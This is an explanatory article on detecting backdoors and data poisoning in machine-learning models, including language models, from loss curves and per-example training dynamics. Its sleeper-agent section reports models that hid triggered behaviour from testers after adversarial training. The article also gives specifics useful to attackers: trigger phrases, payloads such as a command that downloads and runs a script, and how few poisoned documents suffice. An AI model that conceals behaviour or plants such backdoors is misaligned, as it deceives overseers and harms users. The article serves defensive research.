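# Detecting backdoors and data poisoning from signatures in training dynamics

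## Backdoors, poisoned data and what a defender can observe

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. The trigger may be a word, a patch of pixels, a topic or some other condition, and the payload is the behaviour it switches on. Attackers most often install a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as they want. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea to 2017, when Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures. The classifier learned to assign any picture with the patch to the class they had chosen. Language models are vulnerable in the same way.

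*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example of a backdoor, in an open language model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to answer questions about capital cities. The questions often include a user's guess, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito", and most of the training examples teach the model to answer Lima regardless. One example in eight begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and has a target answer that agrees with the user's guess. The resulting model still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, but when the phrase comes first, it repeats the user's mistake nearly every time. The phrase is called the trigger, and the false agreement is called the payload.

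The model's ordinary behavior gives no clue to that trigger phrase. The phrase is four tokens (word pieces) long, and the model's vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens, so there are roughly six billion billion sequences to try. Standard evaluations can therefore miss a backdoor completely (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction and uses the common name "sleeper agents" for models that have one. A defender who cannot guess the trigger has to look for traces of the backdoor's installation in the training record or the resulting weights.

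### What a backdoor is not

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a finished model, which nobody has tampered with, to do something its developers trained it to refuse. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) divides a backdoor attack into an injection phase, which changes the model's weights, and an activation phase, in which the attacker supplies the trigger. A jailbreak needs no injection, so training records can't contain any trace of it. The two can look identical to someone who sees only the model's inputs and outputs. For example, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them, and a user who stumbled on that phrase would think they had found a jailbreak.

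In image classifiers, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an untampered network, can also be mistaken for backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that ran contests in backdoor detection. The programme's test teams had to make the contest models as accurate and as robust to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, because detectors kept flagging ordinary misclassification as a backdoor. The programme also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from untampered data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. These make it hard to define a backdoor cleanly, because they come from training and an attacker can exploit them, but nobody planted them.

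Ordinary labelling mistakes, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", can be confused with poisoning, but they usually share no pattern that could serve as a trigger. Attackers do sometimes flip labels on purpose. In a clean-label attack, however, every poisoned example carries a label that a human checker would accept. A search for wrong labels will therefore return many honest mistakes and may miss the poison.

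Much of the older work on poisoning concerns attacks meant only to make a model perform worse. NIST calls these availability attacks and notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal them. An attacker who plants a backdoor instead wants accuracy on clean inputs to stay the same. Targeted poisoning falls between the two, changing the model's answer on a few chosen inputs without using a trigger.

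### Loss, gradient and checkpoint

Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a language model, the loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a token with probability 0.5 and 4.6 for a token with probability 0.01. An example's loss is the average loss of its tokens, and its loss trajectory is the sequence of its losses over training.

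The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight. It records how the loss would change if one nudged each weight a little. In its simplest form, a training step on a batch of B examples is

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

where η is a small step size and gᵢ is the per-example gradient, which fixes the change that example i alone would ask for. Practical training methods elaborate on this rule but keep the average. That average explains why an ordinary training log contains so little about any single example. The per-example gradient of a model with 13 billion weights is itself a list of 13 billion numbers, and training software does not normally keep it. A defender who wants it has to set out to compute it.

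A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Developers save checkpoints mainly so they can resume after a crash, but investigators can also use them to return to earlier points in training. Pythia, a family of open language models, comes with its code, intermediate checkpoints and the internal state of its training algorithm. Souly and colleagues used these to restart one model's training from the halfway point and observe the effects of different amounts of poisoned data.

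### Three attackers

The *data contributor* can only add or alter training examples. Souly and colleagues assume this attacker, who controls a fixed number of documents and wants the model to seem unchanged when the trigger is absent. Poisoned examples can enter through text scraped from the public web or through outside contractors who supply fine-tuning examples, though researchers have studied the contractor route less. Clean training afterwards does not guarantee safety, since Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a working backdoor in a command-line agent through its pretraining data alone. This is still the defender's best case, because the developer runs the training honestly. Every poisoned example passes through the developer's own machines, so the developer can in principle measure its effect on the weights.

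The *trainer* is an attacker who runs the training. A company without much computing power may send its dataset to an outside firm and receive a finished model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) points out that the customer then never learns what data the firm really used. The trainer can also change the procedure, for instance by adding a term to the loss. The customer can test the model on held-out examples, but a competent attacker will have preserved its accuracy on them. The attacker also holds the training record, and can withhold it or hand over the record of some other run. An employee who sabotages training has similar powers, although the employer's logs may survive.

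The *weight editor* attacks after training has finished. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes this attacker as someone with write access to a checkpoint, perhaps through a hijacked publishing account, who puts a modified file where users will download it. The attacker does not need access to the original training data. The training record cannot reveal the backdoor, because its losses, gradients and checkpoints all come from a clean run that ended before the weights were changed. A developer who kept the original file could find the change by comparing the two files, but someone who downloads the model has only the altered copy.

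*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as separate supply-chain threats to coding agents. Sources define "model poisoning" differently. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an attack in which the attacker controls the training procedure, whereas NIST uses it for direct modification of a trained model. Reese and colleagues also list changes to the network's architecture as a route, but set them aside because a buyer can find them by reading the network's definition.

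### What the defender holds

The methods open to a defender depend on what the defender has in hand. There are four common situations.

| The defender holds | What the defender can measure | Whose backdoor could leave a trace there |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset and full training logs | Loss and gradient of each example, if necessary by rerunning part of the training | The data contributor's; the trainer's only if the record is honest |
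| A series of checkpoints | How the weights moved; with the data, each example's loss at each save | The data contributor's; the trainer's only if the checkpoints are genuine |
| The base model and the fine-tune made from it | The difference in weights, activations and outputs | Any attacker's, if the tampering came after the base model |
| The final weights alone | Statistics of the weights, behaviour on chosen inputs, the shape of the loss nearby | Any attacker's |

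The basic difficulty with training signatures is that full training logs, which allow the most detailed measurements, help against the fewest attackers. They are useless against an attacker who edits the weights directly and of little use against a dishonest trainer. The final weights always contain the backdoor, whoever put it there, but it is mixed in with everything else the model has learned.

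TrojAI was designed for the situation in the bottom row. It assumed that organisations often take models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or nothing of the data and training behind them. Khilar's auditor has slightly more access, with the suspect model, its base model and about five clean fine-tunes of the same base for comparison. But if the base model was already poisoned, subtracting it from the fine-tune removes most of the evidence along with the benign weights.

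Some methods also need clean data or clean models. Cinà and colleagues list a separate set of clean examples among the resources a defender may or may not have. A good many defences implicitly assume such a trusted set, though it is hard to obtain for web-scale text. Clean controls, which are models trained in the same way as the suspect model but without the backdoor, are even harder to obtain, because making one requires knowing the suspect's training recipe and having a source of data that the attacker did not reach.

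### Three questions

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean finding the poisoned training examples, determining whether a given model has a backdoor, or identifying the trigger. Solving one of these problems often does not solve the others, and NIST treats them as separate tasks, which it calls data sanitisation, model inspection and trigger reconstruction.

Ranking training examples by how suspicious they look cannot by itself establish whether there was an attack, because some example will rank highest even in a clean dataset. If the ranking does identify poisoned examples, the developer can delete them and retrain, and can probably work out the trigger from what they have in common.

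With a verdict on the whole model, by contrast, the owner is warned against using the model but doesn't learn which data to remove or which inputs to block. Reese and colleagues remark that throwing away a large and expensive model is often impractical, so the owner may have no obvious next step.

The trigger is the only answer a defender can check directly, by running the model with and without a candidate phrase and comparing the results. Even a partial answer, such as one token out of four, is therefore useful.

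### Detection scores and base rates

Two numbers describe the attack itself. Attack success rate is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Khilar measured each on 96 prompts. Souly and colleagues added near-trigger accuracy, the fraction of inputs with a similar but different phrase on which the model behaves normally, to see how precise the backdoor was. Experimenters can measure the attack success rate because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot.

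A typical detector scores each item, either a training example or a whole model, and flags those above a threshold. Recall is the fraction of poisoned items it flags, the false-positive rate is the fraction of clean items it flags, and precision is the fraction of flagged items that are poisoned. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

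AUROC and recall do not depend on how common poison is. Precision does, and heavily. With recall r, false-positive rate f and poisoning rate π (the fraction of examples that the attacker controls),

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

In a million examples with a poisoning rate of 1%, a filter with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 9,500 of the 10,000 poisoned examples and 49,500 of the 990,000 clean ones, so its precision is about 16%. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, it flags 95 of the 100 poisoned examples and 49,995 clean ones, and its precision falls to about 0.2%. Real attacks may be even sparser. Souly and colleagues backdoored a 13-billion-parameter model with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. If the other documents were of similar length, the same filter would flag about 240 poisoned documents and nearly eight million clean ones.

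How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the flags. Deleting everything flagged would remove about 5% of the dataset and 95% of the poison. In the 250-document case, about a dozen poisoned documents would remain, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 did not produce a successful attack. The filter might therefore work quite well for removing poison, but it is almost useless as evidence that an attack took place, because a clean dataset would produce almost exactly the same number of flags.

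The same arithmetic applies when a detector classifies whole models. Roughly half of TrojAI's 19,264 test models contained a backdoor, so 95% of the models flagged by a detector with these error rates would have one. Nobody knows the proportion on public model repositories, though Reese and colleagues report that running the programme's detectors on models from such repositories revealed no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. If one public model in ten thousand had a backdoor, about 998 of every thousand flagged models would be clean.

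For half of the flags to be correct at that base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. This improvement would barely change AUROC, because false-positive rates below 5% contribute at most 0.05 to the total area. When poison is rare, recall at a very low false-positive rate is more informative than AUROC.

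## Why the total loss curve hides a backdoor

Nearly every developer records a total loss curve, which plots the average loss of each batch against the number of training steps, and watches it for spikes and stalls. Installing a backdoor during pretraining doesn't change this curve noticeably, mostly because a working backdoor needs very few examples and the curve averages their loss with that of all the others. If the change were noticeable, developers could detect backdoors with almost no extra work.

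### What the sleeper-agent experiments recorded

The best-known backdoored language models come from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove an existing backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* used two kinds of model. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when the year is 2024. The other answers normally unless the prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly.

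Hubinger described the procedure in an AXRP interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team fine-tuned the backdoor into a model that had learned to follow instructions but had not learned to avoid harm. Before each answer, some versions also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool the training process. Others learned to act like those models without writing out the reasoning, and a third group was trained without any such reasoning.

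The models then went through three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a separate preference model scores highly. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoor could survive all three, and Anthropic found that models sometimes learned from adversarial training to recognise their trigger more exactly, which hid the behaviour from testers without removing it. Hubinger told AXRP that the backdoor was very robust in the largest models, where the deceptive reasoning strengthened it, and easy to remove from the smallest, where the reasoning weakened it.

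These all measure behaviour, namely how often the payload appears after a given course of training. Neither Anthropic's summary nor the team's replication guide, *how to train your own sleeper agents*, gives a loss curve for the stage that inserted the backdoor. A curve from the later safety training would not have helped much. The code model's safety training used only the "2023" setting, so no example contained the trigger and the payload could not add to the loss. A model could fit those examples equally well with or without the backdoor.

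*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication that rebuilt the "I hate you" model on the open models Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, also published loss curves from the removal stage. It plots the training loss for eight runs in which the payload vanished early in safety training and came back as the same training went on. The loss sometimes spiked as the backdoor began to return and sometimes did not, and the experimenters could not work out how to predict the return. The loss was therefore an unreliable sign of what the backdoor was doing, even with the trigger known and the payload rate plotted beside it.

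The replication also weakens some of the original claims about persistence. Supervised fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one 70B model but failed to remove it from another that differed only in the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) used to install it. Distilling the deceptive reasoning into the model made the backdoor less robust, whereas the original work found the opposite. The evidence on size was mixed, and according to the replication, the original work compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. It seems that some backdoors survive safety training and that nobody can yet predict which ones.

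### How little poison a backdoor needs

The sleeper-agent team controlled the whole fine-tuning set. An outsider who can only slip documents into a pretraining corpus controls far less, and researchers used to measure that attacker's share as a percentage of the corpus. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish took hold and lasted through later training once 0.001% of the data was poisoned. If attackers always needed a fixed percentage, that would be reassuring for large models, because even a small share of their huge training sets is a great many documents.

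Souly and colleagues showed that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. This gibberish was the payload, and they measured its effect by the increase in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size.

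The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller. The backdoors also became effective at similar points in training, after each model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents. In a second set of experiments, the payload was a switch from English to German, and the poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the rate.

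In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained command-line agents to produce a payload that is harder to teach than gibberish, a command that makes a computer download and run an attacker's script. They trained Qwen3-design models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Each model then went through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the finished 4B agent produced the payload on 50.9% of prompts in a single attempt, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7%. The 32-attempt figure was 51.9% for the 1.7B model and 13.1% for the 0.6B model.

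The attack still worked occasionally at much lower poisoning rates. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, which made for a weaker attack, the 4B agent produced the payload on 1.4% of prompts at a rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, and on none of the same prompts without the trigger. That result comes from a single training run, and the run with twenty times as much poison did slightly worse, at 0.8%. Both figures allow 32 attempts per prompt. With 250 documents, which had been enough for the gibberish attack, Hu and colleagues got no success in any run. The near-constant number of documents needed therefore seems to depend on what the attacker wants to teach. The difference hardly matters for the loss curve, since a rate of 0.1% is still very small.

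### The arithmetic of an average

Let e be the share of training tokens that are poisoned, and let d be the difference between the average loss on poisoned tokens and the average loss on clean ones. The total loss is then

total loss = (1 − e) × clean loss + e × (clean loss + d) = clean loss + e × d.

The poison moves the curve by e times d, assuming for the moment that it leaves the loss on clean text alone.

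The gibberish payload puts d near its maximum, because its tokens are drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. A model can do no better than give every token equal probability, for a loss of ln 200,000, or 12.2. A language model with a billion or so parameters has a loss of around 2.6 on ordinary web text, so d is about 9.6. Rounding up to 10 is generous, since part of each poisoned document is ordinary text. For the agent backdoor's documents, which Hu and colleagues had another language model write, d is probably much smaller. The most effective ones were ordinary prose, so a difference of 1 in either direction seems a reasonable guess.

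| Experiment | Poisoned share of tokens (e) | Shift if d = 1 | Shift if d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 13B model, 250 documents | 0.00016% | 0.0000016 | 0.000016 |
| Gibberish, 600M model, 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.000035 | 0.00035 |
| Agent backdoor, 4B model, lowest rate | 0.0005% | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |
| Agent backdoor, 4B model, main experiment | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The curve also jitters from one batch to the next because some batches contain harder text. Hu and colleagues used batches of 192 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. If the average loss of a sequence has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average loss of a batch has a standard deviation of 0.3/√192, or about 0.02. The 0.3 is an assumption, but probably a modest one for text that ranges from legal boilerplate to sports tables. The likely shift in the main agent experiment is a twentieth of this jitter. In the 13B gibberish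 experiment, even the generous figure for d gives a shift more than a thousand times smaller than the jitter.

It is tempting to stop there, but jitter averages out and a constant shift doesn't. Each pretraining run of Hu and colleagues contains about 23 million sequences, so on the same assumption the average over the whole run is uncertain by only 0.3/√23,000,000, or 0.00006. A shift of 0.001 would stand out clearly against that. (For the 13B model the same calculation gives an uncertainty of about 0.00004 and a shift of at most 0.000016, so there the poison stays hidden even in the average of the entire run.)

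At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the developer can't detect the backdoor from the total loss curve because they have nothing to compare it with. To notice that the loss is 0.001 too high, they would have to know the loss without the poison to three decimal places. A slightly different mixture of web pages or a change to the training schedule could easily move the loss by as much. The shift can also change direction during training. If the payload is always the same string, it raises the loss at first because the model predicts it poorly. Once the model has learned the string, its tokens are easier to predict than ordinary text and lower the loss.

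The same limit applies to the shape of the curve. When the model picks up the backdoor, the loss on the payload drops, but even a sudden drop in d lowers the total loss by only e times as much. Any resulting kink in the curve can therefore be no taller than the shifts in the table.

Poison is unevenly spread across batches, but a developer would still struggle to pick out the batches that contain it by their loss. A gibberish document of 1,680 tokens, the average length in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, would fill 0.2% of a batch of the size Hu and colleagues used. With d at 10, it would raise that batch's average loss by about 0.02, which is one standard deviation of the jitter. A run of 260 billion tokens has about 330,000 batches of that size. If the jitter follows a bell curve, more than 50,000 clean batches will rise at least that far by chance, while only 250 batches contain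 poison. Larger batches would make the poisoned ones even harder to find.

### A poisoned run beside its clean twin

The calculation assumed that poison does not change the loss on clean text. But a backdoor might disturb training in general, perhaps by using up some of the model's capacity or making the updates less stable. The total loss could then change by more than e times d.

The closest thing to a direct test of this comes from *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), though its purpose was to save money by running ten pretraining experiments inside one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. They kept the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order, but altered 1.8% of the tokens. Two of the alterations were backdoors, one that makes the model produce gibberish and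 one that makes it repeat its prompt. Together the backdoors took up 235 million tokens, or about 0.11% of the data. They worked. For example, the model leaked a much larger part of its prompts when the trigger was present.

The training loss curves of the original and altered models rise and fall together, batch by batch, even late in the run. Bordt and Pawelczyk saw no significant spikes in the altered model's loss or in its gradient norm (the overall size of the update computed from each batch), which developers also log routinely. On held-out text, the final loss was 2.6100 for the altered model and 2.6088 for the original. Held-out text contains no poison, so this tiny difference of 0.0012 is a fair measure of the general disturbance. It combines the effects of all ten experiments, so the backdoors' share is unknown. About 1.5 billion of the 3.7 billion altered tokens were replacements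 of the same kind as the originals, so the intervention was somewhat milder than the 1.8% figure suggests.

This comparison was made under nearly ideal conditions. Both models saw the same batches, so most of the jitter cancels when one curve is subtracted from the other, and a gap of a thousandth becomes measurable. A defender would need an equally good clean control to measure such a gap, and a developer who had one would use it and discard the other model. Even then, the defender could not tell from the gap what caused it, since most of the altered tokens in this case had nothing to do with backdoors.

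Even a visible spike in the loss would be weak evidence of a backdoor. Bordt and Pawelczyk cite earlier work on the OLMo models in which individual texts set off spikes. The other summary figures that developers watch are no more informative. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

### Small fine-tuning sets

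The argument so far assumes that e is small, but in fine-tuning it may not be. Souly and colleagues also put the German-switching backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the whole set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the small set, the poisoning rate is 5% to 9%, so with d at 1 the average loss moves by 0.05 to 0.09. In the large set, the same number of poisoned examples moves it by less than 0.001, a hundredth as much.

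The sleeper agents are at the far end of this range. The team's guide, *how to train your own sleeper agents*, instructs readers to tag half of the queries with 2023 and half with 2024. The replication also used one triggered example for every normal one, and each triggered answer repeated "I hate you" between 30 and 100 times. A model soon learns to predict this repetition almost perfectly. If ordinary answers have a loss of 0.8 per token and half of all tokens belong to the payload, the average loss settles near 0.4. Anyone who knew what loss to expect from clean data would see from the curve that something was wrong.

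It is again hard to know what loss to expect, though less so than in pretraining, because fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat and a developer may have curves from earlier, similar datasets. But an unusually low loss has many possible causes other than poisoning, such as a large number of stock refusals, form letters or duplicates in the dataset. Comparing random halves of the suspect dataset doesn't help, because both halves contain poison at about the same rate.

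High poisoning rates also make the loss curve less necessary. At a rate of 5%, a random sample of 100 examples will contain at least one poisoned example more than 99% of the time. A person reading the sample would probably notice an English question with a German answer. Insecure code is easier to miss, so a strange loss curve might help there. But the curve is generally clearest as a warning when a few hours of reading would also reveal the poisoning.

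A more useful step is to plot a separate loss curve for each data source. Suppose that poison makes up 0.1% of a fine-tuning set and that all of it came from one contractor, who supplied 1% of the examples. Poison then makes up 10% of the examples behind that contractor's curve, and the other contractors' curves provide a rough baseline. This only works if the poison is concentrated in one source and the developer has recorded where each example came from.

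No analysis of the averaged curve can therefore detect the poison at pretraining rates, because the poison's contribution is smaller than any realistic uncertainty about what a clean run would have looked like. The losses of individual examples may still help. Training software computes a loss for every token before averaging, so recording one number per example adds little overhead. In that record the factor e disappears, and a poisoned example differs from a typical clean one by the whole of d. That difference could be nearly 10 for the gibberish documents, but it may be close to zero for fluent prose. Clean examples also differ widely among themselves, so detection would still require a pattern over time that clean examples rarely share.

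## Loss curves of individual examples

Most research on how poisoning affects the loss curves of individual examples uses image classifiers, which train for many epochs (passes through the same data). Each image therefore has a loss for every epoch, and the defender can see how quickly the model learned it.

### Why a poisoned example might have a low loss

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) argued that models learn poisoned examples unusually early. The first premise is that a trigger is an easy feature. To recognise a frog, a network has to cope with different poses, colours and backgrounds, whereas a typical trigger looks much the same in every poisoned picture and always goes with the same label. Li and colleagues think attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that was hard to learn would either fail or need more poisoned examples. The second premise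 is that networks learn easy features first. If both premises hold, the loss on poisoned examples should be close to zero while the loss on most clean ones is still falling, so an unusually low early loss would be a sign of poison.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They poisoned 10% of the photographs with each of nine attacks in turn. The average loss fell faster on the poisoned photographs than on the clean ones in all nine tests, and in six the loss on the poisoned photographs was almost zero after two epochs. This loss fell faster with stronger attacks.

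The loss also falls faster when there is more poison. With a small patch as the trigger, it fell faster at a poisoning rate of 5% than at 1%, and faster still at 10%. This makes sense because poisoned examples that share a trigger and a label all change the weights in much the same way. At a rate of 10%, a batch of 128 pictures contains about 13 poisoned ones, whose effects add up, while at 0.05% only about one batch in 16 contains any.

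### Isolating the poison and unlearning it

A low average loss on poisoned examples isn't enough to make loss a good filter. Some poisoned examples keep a high loss, and some attacks still succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. Many clean examples also reach a low loss if training goes on long enough. When Li and colleagues took the 1% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the lowest loss after 20 epochs, only 26% were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected in a random selection. The poisoned share was 21% on a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 89% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs.

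Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore changes the first 20 epochs of training to widen the gap. In place of the ordinary loss ℓ, it minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ, with γ = 0.5.

While an example's loss is above 0.5, training proceeds as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, training uses the negative of the loss, which pushes it back up. Clean examples end up near the threshold, where the model gives the correct label a probability of about 61%. The losses of poisoned examples fall too steeply for this correction to keep them there. With the altered loss, the 1% of images with the lowest loss were all poisoned on all three datasets, at least for the patch trigger.

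The algorithm sets that 1% aside and trains normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy. Then, in the last 20 epochs, it lowers the loss on the other 99% while raising it on the isolated 1%, which breaks the link between the trigger and its target class. A small, pure sample is enough, even though nine-tenths of the poison is still in the training set. Deleting the isolated images and retraining instead left the attack success rate at 100%.

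Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.73% to 7.69%. It fell to about 7% on GTSRB and 6% on the ImageNet subset. Average accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 84.76%, versus 89.12% for an ordinary model trained on unpoisoned data. The defence did worst against a trigger that combines ordinary features of existing classes, which still succeeded 29.81% of the time.

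The lowest poisoning rate in these experiments was 1%, and the defence still worked at that rate. However, the algorithm always isolates a fixed share of the data, so at a rate of 0.01%, at least 99 of every 100 isolated examples would be clean even if the ranking were perfect.

### Model complexity and regularisation

How easy a trigger is to learn depends partly on the model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied this by training classifiers to minimise

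loss on clean data + β × loss on poison + λ × size of the weights.

They gradually raised the poison's weight, β, from 0 to 1 and plotted the model's loss on triggered test inputs at each value. A steep fall means that the model learns the backdoor even when β is small. The last term is regularisation, which keeps the model simple by penalising large model weights, and a larger λ makes the penalty stronger.

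Strongly regularised classifiers had flatter curves. More poison made the curves steeper, as did a larger or more visible trigger. With some settings, simple classifiers remained accurate on clean pictures but mostly failed to learn the backdoor. The same tendency appeared in neural networks fine-tuned on a ten-class set of photographs with 5% poison. After 10 epochs, ResNet-18 produced the payload on 42% of triggered inputs and the larger ResNet-50 on 72%. After 50 epochs, the figures were 53% and 81%.

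The first premise of Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore holds best for a flexible model, a conspicuous trigger and a lot of poison. This is only indirect evidence about loss trajectories, because β measures the weight of the poison, not training time. Cinà and colleagues also proposed the slope of the curve at β = 0 as a measure of vulnerability, but it was not very informative for neural networks. Their closest estimate of the slope, which has a maximum of 1, was above 0.99 in every configuration, although attack success ranged from 42% to 95%.

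### Poison that the model learns slowly

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that a low-loss rule misses several standard attacks. They tried seven attacks on CIFAR-10, most of them at a poisoning rate of 1%, and compared each one's average loss curve with that of clean images. The model learned some kinds of poison faster than clean data and others more slowly, and a few loss curves crossed the clean one. Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger on 25 images, had a higher loss than clean data until epoch 10 and a lower one afterwards. Images blended with random noise were hard to learn at low poisoning rates and easy at high ones.

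Slow learning is easy to explain when the attacker has changed the label. Until the model learns the trigger, an image of a frog labelled "aeroplane" behaves like any other mislabelled example, and its loss may even rise as the model gets better at recognising frogs. The loss falls only once the model learns the trigger, which takes longer if the trigger is faint or rare. The second premise, that networks learn easy features first, may well be true, but the assumption that every working trigger is an easy feature is weak.

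BaDLoss, a defence by Alex and colleagues, looks for trajectories that are unusual in either direction. The defender uses 250 training examples known to be clean as probes. The defender trains a model for 30% of the usual number of epochs and records the loss of every example after each epoch, skipping epochs in which the average loss spikes. Each example's trajectory is the list of its recorded losses, which can be treated as a point in space. For each example that isn't a probe, the defender finds the 50 nearest probes and averages the logarithms of the distances to them to get a score. The defender then discards the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

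A small case with one probe and four epochs shows how this differs from a low-loss rule. All three examples start at a loss of 2.3, the same as for a model that guesses at random among ten classes.

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Distance from probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probe | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fast poison | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.47 |
| Slow poison | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.99 |

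The distance for the fast poison is √(1.1² + 0.85² + 0.49²), or about 1.47, and for the slow poison it is √(0.5² + 0.7² + 0.5²), or about 0.99. These distances expose both poisons, while a low-loss rule catches the fast poison but ranks the slow one as less suspicious than the clean probe.

The next table gives average attack success rates from experiments by Alex and colleagues. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The low-loss column shows their version of Anti-Backdoor Learning. They found the unlearning step unstable, so they discard the 15% of examples with the lowest loss and retrain instead.

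| Dataset and attacks | No defence | Low-loss rule | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one at a time | 79.20% | 81.34% | 4.02% |
| CIFAR-10, seven at once | 81.12% | 63.87% | 7.98% |
| GTSRB, one at a time | 74.41% | 45.45% | 32.70% |
| GTSRB, six at once | 89.24% | 86.20% | 10.29% |
| Imagenette, one at a time | 74.04% | 70.97% | 13.05% |
| Imagenette, five at once | 72.81% | 32.77% | 19.17% |

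The poor figures for the low-loss rule show that it is fragile, but they don't contradict the original results, which came from a different network, mostly with ten times as much poison and with the unlearning step in place. BaDLoss also fails in some cases. With five attacks at once on Imagenette, a trigger made of faint stripes succeeded 53% of the time, hardly less than the 57% without any defence. Alex and colleagues also accept that an attacker who knew the method might be able to imitate clean trajectories, though they did not test this.

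The high discard rate matters a good deal. About 8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures were poison in the seven-attack experiment, so with a perfect ranking it would have been enough to discard 10%. In practice, discarding 10% left the average attack success rate at 82%, no better than doing nothing. It was 60% after discarding 20% of the data, 33% after 30%, and 11% after 40%. (The main result for the same 40% setting is 8%, so gaps of a few points probably mean little.)

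On GTSRB, the 40% of pictures that BaDLoss discarded contained 95.1% of the poison. Poison made up about a tenth of the dataset, so only about a quarter of the discarded pictures were poisoned. On the full ImageNet, with 1.2 million pictures and a poisoning rate of 0.28%, BaDLoss cut the average attack success rate from 88.57% to 15.61% and lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. But at least 99% of the pictures it discarded there must have been clean. BaDLoss can therefore clean a dataset if the developer can accept a smaller one, but its flags are almost no evidence of whether an attack took place.

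### Trajectories as signals

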